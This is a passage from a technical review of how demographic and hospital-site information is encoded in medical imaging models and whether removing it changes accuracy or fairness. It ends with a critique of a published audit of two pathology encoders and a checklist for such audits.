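This measure alone accounted for 50.6% of the variation in dependence across the 1,440 combinations. Adding the probe score explained only another 0.6 percentage points, in an analysis limited to the 22 attributes with two categories. The choice of encoder made no detectable difference, and any two encoders ranked the attributes almost identically (correlations above 0.96). A classifier may gain from information about heart failure because heart failure and fluid around the lungs tend to occur together. Sex is easy to read from an X-ray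 but provides little information about these ten findings.

The odds ratio is only a rough guide, however. Race and age had nearly the same average association with the findings (0.24 and 0.23), but removing age lowered performance by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues explain that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from other conditions. Stronger associations went with greater dependence in nine of the ten findings. But when they fitted the relationship to nine findings and applied it to the tenth, it predicted better than a simple average in only six cases.

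Part of this relationship also comes from linear removal itself. Removing heart failure also removes some signs of the fluid that often accompanies it. Similarly, when He and colleagues erased chest tubes, collapsed lungs became harder to detect. The stronger the association between the attribute and the finding, the more of the finding disappears, whether or not the original classifier relied on the attribute. Kim and colleagues therefore describe dependence as an association, not as proof that a model relies on heart failure itself.

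Low dependence also needs careful interpretation, because the retrained classifier can make up for the missing information with other features and because overall AUROC responds weakly to differences between groups. In the example with groups A and B, a shift of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would still lower detection in B by 7 percentage points but would change the overall AUROC by only 0.0016. The figure of 0.0015 for race therefore shows that a classifier can do without race's linear trace with little loss of accuracy, which doesn't rule out an effect of race on some people's predictions.

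#### How far the results extend

All the X-rays in the main analysis came from one hospital, and 60.5% were taken with portable machines, mostly for intensive-care and emergency patients. The relationship between odds ratios and dependence remains untested elsewhere because no other public collection links chest X-rays to patients' other conditions. The results also come from frozen encoders, and training the whole network could change which attributes matter.

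Two further checks supported the results. An X-ray that suggests heart failure can lead a doctor to record that diagnosis, which would inflate the odds ratios for heart failure. But leaving out the five conditions that doctors can judge from an X-ray barely changed the slope of the relationship (0.027 against 0.029). Kim and colleagues also repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method and found the same order, with sex and race lowest, though both still had a small effect.

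### Why removing race left the gap almost unchanged

Across nine encoders and ten findings, AUROC was on average 0.069 higher for the best-served racial group than for the worst-served. For the six main encoders, removing race changed this gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, whether or not race was also removed. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap does not come from a linear pathway from race to the prediction.

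The method almost guarantees that removing race has no effect on this gap. Linear residualisation subtracts one fixed vector from every Black patient's representation, another from every White patient's, and so on. In a linear classifier with fixed weights, this shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount, so the ranking within each group, and therefore its AUROC, does not change. Only retraining the classifier can change the AUROCs, and here it changed them very little. In the example with groups A and B, linear removal would bring detection to 77% in both groups, an improvement for B, but both AUROCs would stay at 0.92.

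A better test would compare error rates at a fixed threshold before and after the removal. Kim and colleagues found that error rates differed more between groups than AUROC did. For age and race, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged differed by 0.14 to 0.17, while AUROC differed by 0.05 to 0.07. But they report how the removal affected only the AUROC gaps. They again found near-zero dependence on race and a persistent gap in a second collection, CheXpert Plus, but that check has the same weakness.

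It is also unclear how much of the average AUROC gap of 0.069 is a real disadvantage. Averaged over the findings, AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767 in all four racial groups, so it was not much lower for any group overall. The analysis allowed groups as small as 30 images. If half of those images showed the finding, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 would be about 0.09, which is larger than the average gap. Base rates differed between racial groups by up to 0.20, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these differences, together with differences in how the findings look, produce the gap. The evidence that base rates contribute is weak, since their correlation with AUROC was only −0.21.

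### The earlier studies that linked encoding to disparity

Work on chest X-rays between 2022 and 2024 mostly treated encoding as a likely cause of unequal errors. It began with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya and colleagues decoded race from a disease-detection network even though race and disease were only weakly correlated. They measured only encoding, and inferred from it that such networks might come to rely on race.

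What such a network recognises is still uncertain. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions carried over to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This explanation may not apply to networks that predict race from chest X-rays, because they were more accurate and did well on datasets they had not trained on.

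Glocker and colleagues objected to that inference in 2023. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, the same group then examined an encoder trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Sexes or racial groups differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons along the three directions in which the encoder's vectors varied most, compared with 4 of 12 for a network trained directly on the CheXpert data.

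Classifiers built on that encoder also had larger subgroup gaps. The study measured performance as the share of true cases detected minus the false alarm rate. This measure was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for women on "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. But two networks are too few to show that stronger encoding caused the larger gaps. The encoder was also frozen and did worse overall, and the comparison network had been trained on images from the same hospital as the test images.

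Yuzhe Yang led two relevant studies in 2024. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports without disease labels. On 666 X-rays, the rate at which CheXzero missed disease varied more between groups than three radiologists' rates did. Probes also decoded age and race from CheXzero's vectors better than radiologists could from the images. The study suggests that this encoding might cause the unequal errors, but it did not test this by changing the encoding. CheXzero also raised fewer false alarms in the groups where it missed disease more often. A shift in scores like the one between groups A and B would produce that pattern, whatever caused the shift.

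*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. It then measured how well a linear probe could decode each attribute, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in those predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in those predicting collapsed lungs.

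Training methods designed to counter shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC, at least on data from the same hospital as the training data. But in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps at that hospital tended to have larger gaps at other hospitals. Choosing the networks that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing those with the smallest gaps at the original one. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) similarly found that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

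These correlations are suggestive, but a setting that weakens the encoding of race can also change many other features of a network. When Brown and colleagues varied the encoding of age directly, the encoding was associated with unfairness only if age and disease were correlated in the training data.

#### Whether the results conflict

The 2024 study's results and those of Kim and colleagues could both be correct, even for the same model. The 2024 study trained its 3,456 networks in full on data where disease and patients' attributes were related, so the networks could build those relations into their features. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen encoders. More importantly, the 2024 study measured gaps in error rates at a threshold, which a shift in one group's scores can produce. Kim and colleagues' removal tests compared AUROC computed within each group, which such a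 shift doesn't affect.

The 2024 study favours choosing models that encode the least about patients' attributes, while Kim and colleagues recommend first examining the attributes with the highest odds ratios at the hospital where the model will run. For a network trained in full and used with a threshold, the 2024 evidence is more relevant. For a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, neither study reports the decisive experiment, which would be to remove race from the encoder's representations and then compare error rates by group, preferably at a new hospital.

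### Is encoding itself a bias?

Krug and Stober probed networks for race, age and gender in face photographs. They treat a probe's high accuracy in telling groups apart as a sign that a layer is biased, but add that whether this does harm depends on the task. They argue that a system for granting loans should not be able to distinguish the groups, while a system for personalising medical treatment may need to.

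Zakizadeh and Pilehvar are stricter and count only gender information beyond what an untrained network provides. Their results show that this measure can diverge from the model's behaviour. Further training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, slightly lowered BERT-base's score on a test of gender stereotypes (from 58.0 to 57.3, where 50 is unbiased), but the gender information in its last layer rose from 23.5 to 24.6 on their compression measure.

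By contrast, training language models to predict people's occupations sharply reduced the gender information in their layers, often to below the level in an untrained network. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the remaining bias may lie in the final classification layer. By their definition, every layer of such an encoder could be unbiased while the model still misclassified women's occupations.

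Others hold that encoding shows only that a model could use the attribute. Sourget and colleagues note that decoding sex, age or race from an encoder does not show that a later task uses them as shortcuts. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that encoding and unfairness were closely correlated, but it also says that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

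This dispute is partly about how to define "bias", but the definition matters in practice. If an encoder is biased whenever sex can be decoded from its representations, then nearly every chest X-ray encoder is biased, because the images show anatomy that differs by sex. The term then no longer separates encoders that lead to unequal care from those that don't. It seems better to call encoding a risk and keep "bias" for unequal or unjustified effects on people.

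#### Reasons to treat encoding as a risk

People who release an encoder can't know what others will build on it, or whether race and diagnosis will be correlated in the data those others use for training. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* argues that the risk of bias is greater when the encoder stays frozen, because later training can't change its features. The developers of the encoder in that study offered only its output vectors, so users couldn't retrain it. Some systems have no prediction layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give the example of a program that ranks job candidates by comparing the vectors of their CVs with the vector of the vacancy, so gender information in the vectors could affect the ranking directly.

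Correlations between attributes and disease also vary between hospitals. A model that gains accuracy from a patient's age where it was trained may lose accuracy where age and disease are less strongly correlated. The external results from the 3,456 networks suggest that weaker encoding of such attributes gives some protection against this loss.

An encoded attribute can compromise privacy even if no prediction uses it. A hospital might share vectors instead of images to protect its patients, but anyone with suitable labelled examples could train a probe to infer each patient's sex or race. Vectors can also reveal identity. Bajar and colleagues used them to match brain scans from the same person.

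#### Reasons not to demand its removal

When an attribute helps cause a disease, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends matching the model's reliance on the attribute to its true causal effect rather than eliminating that reliance.

Removal can also harm the patients it is meant to help. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, overall AUROC fell by 0.026 and the gaps by sex and age did not narrow. Enforcing equal error rates can make a model worse for every group, which is called levelling down. If a model that missed 20% of cases in one group and 30% in the other is changed to miss 30% in both, the error rates become equal, but the first group is worse off and the second is no better off.

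A removal requirement would be hard to verify with a linear probe, which can miss information that a nonlinear probe still recovers. It would also be hard to meet. Sourget and colleagues found that the differences between groups were small and spread across many of the numbers in a vector, so developers can't remove them by deleting a few numbers.

A more practical rule would require developers to publish what probes can decode from an encoder and to let users retrain it. It would also require anyone who builds a classifier on the encoder to report error rates and calibration for each group at the threshold doctors will use.

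## Judging a published audit of two pathology models

In February 2026, Sildnes and colleagues published an audit that applied a linear probe and UMAP to two pathology encoders. They took the results to suggest that one encoder, Phikon-v2, "is aware of and uses" traces of the site that supplied a slide, and that the other does not. The article gives enough detail to check most steps of that argument.

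The group also uses the audit to demonstrate its free software, feature-inspect. A user supplies vectors with a label for each, and the software returns a probe score and interactive maps with sliders for n_neighbors and min_dist. It can run every few passes during training, and the group suggests stopping training when a score crosses a threshold. A developer who did this would also need a task score, because a network may be poor at identifying sites only because it has learned very little. The probe is fast enough for repeated use, taking about 30 seconds to fit to 67,655 tiles on a consumer graphics card. In the software's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *feature-inspect*, the group advises using the metrics cautiously.

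### The design and the scores

The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas and show squamous cell carcinoma of the lung. The collection holds 1,100 slides of frozen tissue from 495 patients at 35 institutions, all scanned with the same scanner model. Sildnes and colleagues chose the five sites with the most tiles. Three are American cancer centres, and the other two, Indivumed and Asterand, supply tissue samples.

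Phikon-v2 has 307 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 460 million tiles from public collections, including this archive. Sildnes and colleagues trained the second encoder, an Inception-V4 network, on the lung slides alone. They used a contrastive method, which trains a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of one tile and different vectors for different tiles.

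For the probe, they took equal numbers of tiles from each site and from cancer stages I, II and III, and kept all of a patient's tiles in the same split. That left 49,480 training tiles and 10,602 test tiles. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Share of training tiles used | Phikon-v2 | Inception-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.1% | 35.6% |
| 25% | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 29.3% |

Balancing the stages is the best feature of the design. In Kömen and colleagues' clinical data for the same cancer and archive, 14 of 38 Indivumed patients had stage III disease, compared with 5 of 37 at the Mayo Clinic. Without balancing, an encoder that detected advanced cancer could appear to identify Indivumed. Before they balanced the stages, Sildnes and colleagues reported 63.2% for Phikon-v2 and 34% for Inception-V4 in a March 2025 preprint. Stage therefore seems to explain little of either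 score, although the number of training tiles also changed.

Some biological differences between sites probably remain. Of the 14 stage III patients at Indivumed, 11 had the more advanced stage IIIB, while all five at the Mayo Clinic had stage IIIA. The collection also includes 347 slides of normal tissue. If the audit includes some of these, balancing by stage does not ensure that every site contributes the same mix of tumour and normal tissue.

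Testing several sample sizes was also worthwhile. Accuracy was still rising between 25% and 100% of the tiles, so a larger training set might well push it above 61.1%. But the smaller samples were made by removing tiles rather than whole patients. The 5% sample still has about 500 tiles per site, probably from most of the training patients, so it can't show how few patients would be enough. Its probes were also trained on only 15% as many examples, counting repeats, because they made 60 passes instead of 20 over a twentieth of the tiles. Part of the fall to 42.9% may therefore come from incomplete fitting.

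Sildnes and colleagues present the work as a partial replication of Kömen and colleagues' 2024 study, which reported site accuracy of about 90%. That study tested the original Phikon, not Phikon-v2, and used chemically fixed tissue instead of frozen tissue. Only three of its five sites are the same. The audit confirms that a probe can identify the site, but the difference between 61% and 90% is weak evidence about either encoder.

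### An interval that is too narrow

The article gives a 95% interval of 61.0 to 61.2 for Phikon-v2, a margin of ±0.1 points. Even if all 10,602 test tiles were independent, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.611 × 0.389 / 10,602), or about ±0.9 points. A margin of ±0.1 would require roughly 900,000 independent tiles.

The likely cause is a mistake in the bootstrap. Sildnes and colleagues resampled the test tiles 100 times, and the spread of those 100 scores should give about ±0.9. Dividing that by √100 gives ±0.09, which matches the published width. If they did this, the interval reflects only how precisely they know the average of the 100 resampled scores, and using 10,000 resamplings would shrink it to about ±0.01 even with no new patients.

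Even ±0.9 is too narrow, because tiles from the same patient tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. Stage IV patients made up 2.56% of those at Indivumed, which is consistent with one patient in 39. If the other sites are of similar size, the test set holds about 30 patients with some 350 tiles each. With a within-patient correlation of 0.2, the margin is about ±8 points. Balancing the stages probably makes the problem worse, because each combination of site and stage supplies about 700 test tiles. If the Mayo Clinic has only about five stage III patients, all 700 of its stage III test tiles may come from one person.

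The main comparison still holds after this correction, with the encoders 25.5 points apart and both scores above 20%. But the narrow intervals can't show that the results are reproducible across folds or that they don't depend on a few unusual slides, both of which Sildnes and colleagues infer from them, because resampling tiles leaves the fitted probe and the test patients unchanged. Cohen's kappa, which they also cite as support, adds no evidence because with five equal classes it only rescales accuracy.

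*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* handles a similar problem better by stating that the spread it reports across training runs does not measure patient-level uncertainty.

### Why the encoders might differ

Sildnes and colleagues offer two explanations for Phikon-v2's higher score. One is that a larger network can learn finer details, including site artifacts. The other is that when the collection is very large, a batch (the group of tiles a network processes together in training) will seldom contain two tiles from one site, so the network can easily use a site's stain to tell a tile from the others in its batch.

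The batch explanation fits contrastive training, where the network has to tell tiles apart. It fits Phikon-v2 less well, because its developers trained one copy of the network to match another's output, which does not directly require telling tiles apart. The size explanation is consistent with Kömen and colleagues' finding that newer encoders, which are mostly larger, tend to carry stronger site signatures. But those encoders also differ in training data and method, and the audit does not vary any of these factors separately.

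Colour processing is at least as plausible an explanation. Before training Inception-V4, Sildnes and colleagues matched the colours of every tile to a reference image. During training, they altered the brightness and contrast of 80% of the tiles by up to 40% and turned 20% of the tiles grey. Contrastive training rewarded the network for ignoring these changes, and therefore some of the differences between laboratories' slides. Ramos and colleagues found that strong colour changes in training reduced camera traces in a similar way. However, Sildnes and colleagues changed hue by only 1%, so their training did less to make the network insensitive to a pinker or more purple stain. Developers of foundation models also alter colours during training. Only retraining Inception-V4 without the colour matching and alterations would show how much they matter.

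The tiles may also have suited Inception-V4 better than Phikon-v2. Sildnes and colleagues cut squares 1,024 pixels wide and shrank them to 299, which reduces the magnification from 20× to about 6×. Inception-V4 was trained on such tiles, while Phikon-v2 was trained on tiles at 20×. If Phikon-v2 was also given the shrunken tiles for its probe, its vectors may be worse than usual, and its site score might be higher at 20×.

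Inception-V4 may instead be a weak encoder that represents both tissue and site poorly. According to the preprint, a network with random parameters would have no bias but would classify badly. Fitting a second probe to the same vectors, to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, would test this. Inception-V4 would be an attractive encoder if it scored 36% on site and 95% on tumour, but not if it scored only 60% on tumour. The README includes example commands for fitting a disease probe to Phikon-v2's vectors and testing it on a second archive, but the article reports no results from a disease probe. Kömen and colleagues do compare the two kinds of accuracy in PathoROB. A figure described in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* shows accuracy for the medical centre beside accuracy for the biological class, with 20 repetitions on each of three datasets.

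Whatever the cause, 35.6% is well above chance. Sildnes and colleagues suggest that Inception-V4 does not detect site artifacts or does not use them, but their own probe shows that the site is linearly decodable from its vectors. The preprint includes the more careful caveat that low probe scores and an unclustered map cannot establish that a model is unbiased.

### Separated colours and cluster scores near zero

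The maps use UMAP's default settings and the same samples of 10,000 and 70,000 tiles for both encoders. Phikon-v2's colours overlap less than Inception-V4's. Sildnes and colleagues also measured how well the points on the maps group by site, using the silhouette score and the adjusted Rand index. But every value lay between −0.07 and 0.18, which would normally mean little or no grouping.

Sildnes and colleagues reasonably explain Phikon-v2's silhouette score by noting that its map has several small clusters for each site. If every site formed ten scattered clusters, each containing only that site's tiles, a tile's average distance to its own site would be about the same as to any other site. The silhouette score would then be near zero even though almost all of a tile's close neighbours came from its own site. They rightly treat these scores only as a screening measure.

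However, the map would look the same if each island held tiles from a single patient or slide. Recolouring the map by patient would help separate the two explanations. Counting neighbours using the full vectors, with tiles from the same patient excluded, would be a stronger test.

The software can also show a map of the raw pixels beside the encoder's map, so readers can see whether the colours already separate without a network. Few audits include this check. It would be stronger with a numerical measure, like those Rahbar obtained by fitting probes to shrunken brain scans and to an untrained network.

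### Whether Phikon-v2 uses the site

The audit contains no task predictions from Phikon-v2, and so no output that could depend on the site. Sildnes and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their results section, since the conclusion refers to signatures that foundation models encode and that can reduce performance at other sites.

Other studies come closer to testing whether a classifier uses site information. De Jong and colleagues found that the misleading neighbours of a tile in Phikon-v2 came mostly from the same medical centre as the tile. This is evidence that the site affects a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2, at least for the cancers they tested.

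How much this matters seems to depend heavily on the task. Akebli and Della Mea tested Phikon-v2 on bowel slides as well as the breast cancer slides. AUROC for telling bowel tumours from benign tissue was 0.995 when the training data included every source, 0.993 on new centres and 0.992 on new scanners. The F1 score for sorting breast tissue into four classes fell from 0.825 to 0.685 on new centres and 0.635 on new scanners. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference, because the tasks also differ in organ and in how the labels were made. A lower score at a new centre also doesn't prove that a classifier used a site shortcut, because unfamiliar stains can distort the features that it properly relies on.

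*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* made the encoder Phikon-v2 less sensitive to stain and scanner, and raised its average AUROC on 38 tasks from CPTAC, another tumour archive, from 0.649 to 0.687. But across seven encoders, scores on one task built from The Cancer Genome Atlas fell in 20 of 21 comparisons. The classifiers may have been exploiting site shortcuts that the fine-tuning removed, or the fine-tuning may have removed useful biological information. The paper concludes that its experiments can't distinguish the two.

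An auditor could extend the audit without much work by training a tumour classifier on Phikon-v2's vectors and applying the erasure and skewed-training tests. Repeating the skewed-training test on Phaet, the less site-sensitive version of Phikon-v2 that Filiot and colleagues released, would show whether a classifier relies less on the site when the vectors encode it more weakly.

### Claims, evidence and missing tests

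| Claim | Evidence in the audit | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Site is linearly decodable from Phikon-v2 | 61.1% on new patients, with stages balanced | Separate scores for tumour and normal tissue |
| The scores are reproducible | Intervals of about ±0.1 from resampled tiles | Resampling of patients; repeated splits |
| Inception-V4 is unaware of site | 35.6%, and a well-mixed map | None needed, as the probe contradicts it |
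| Scale explains the difference | None beyond the two encoders' scores | Tumour probe; retraining with one factor changed |
| Phikon-v2 groups tiles by site | Separated colours, but cluster scores near zero | Map coloured by patient; neighbour counts in the full vectors |
| Phikon-v2 uses site artifacts | None | Erasure or skewed training with a task classifier |

An audit of this kind should report:

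- which claim it tests (encoding, linear decodability, use or a subgroup gap), and why the task should not depend on the variable
- the number of patients, slides and tiles per site in each split, and whether the encoder's training included any of them
- the magnification, colour correction, layer and pooling for each encoder
- how tissue type, disease stage and scanner vary between sites, with probe scores within the main categories
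- the probe's settings, and its score as the number of training patients grows
- the chance level, balanced accuracy, and an interval from resampling patients and repeating the split
- the same probe's score with shuffled labels, on an untrained copy of the encoder and on raw pixels
- a task score from the same vectors
- for a low probe score, the smallest effect that the test could have detected
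- the map's settings and seeds, the number of tiles per patient, and versions coloured by patient and tissue
- neighbour counts in the full representation, leaving out tiles from the same patient
- for any claim of use, the change in task predictions after erasure or skewed training, with a control
- for any claim about unequal performance, error rates for each group at the threshold that doctors would use
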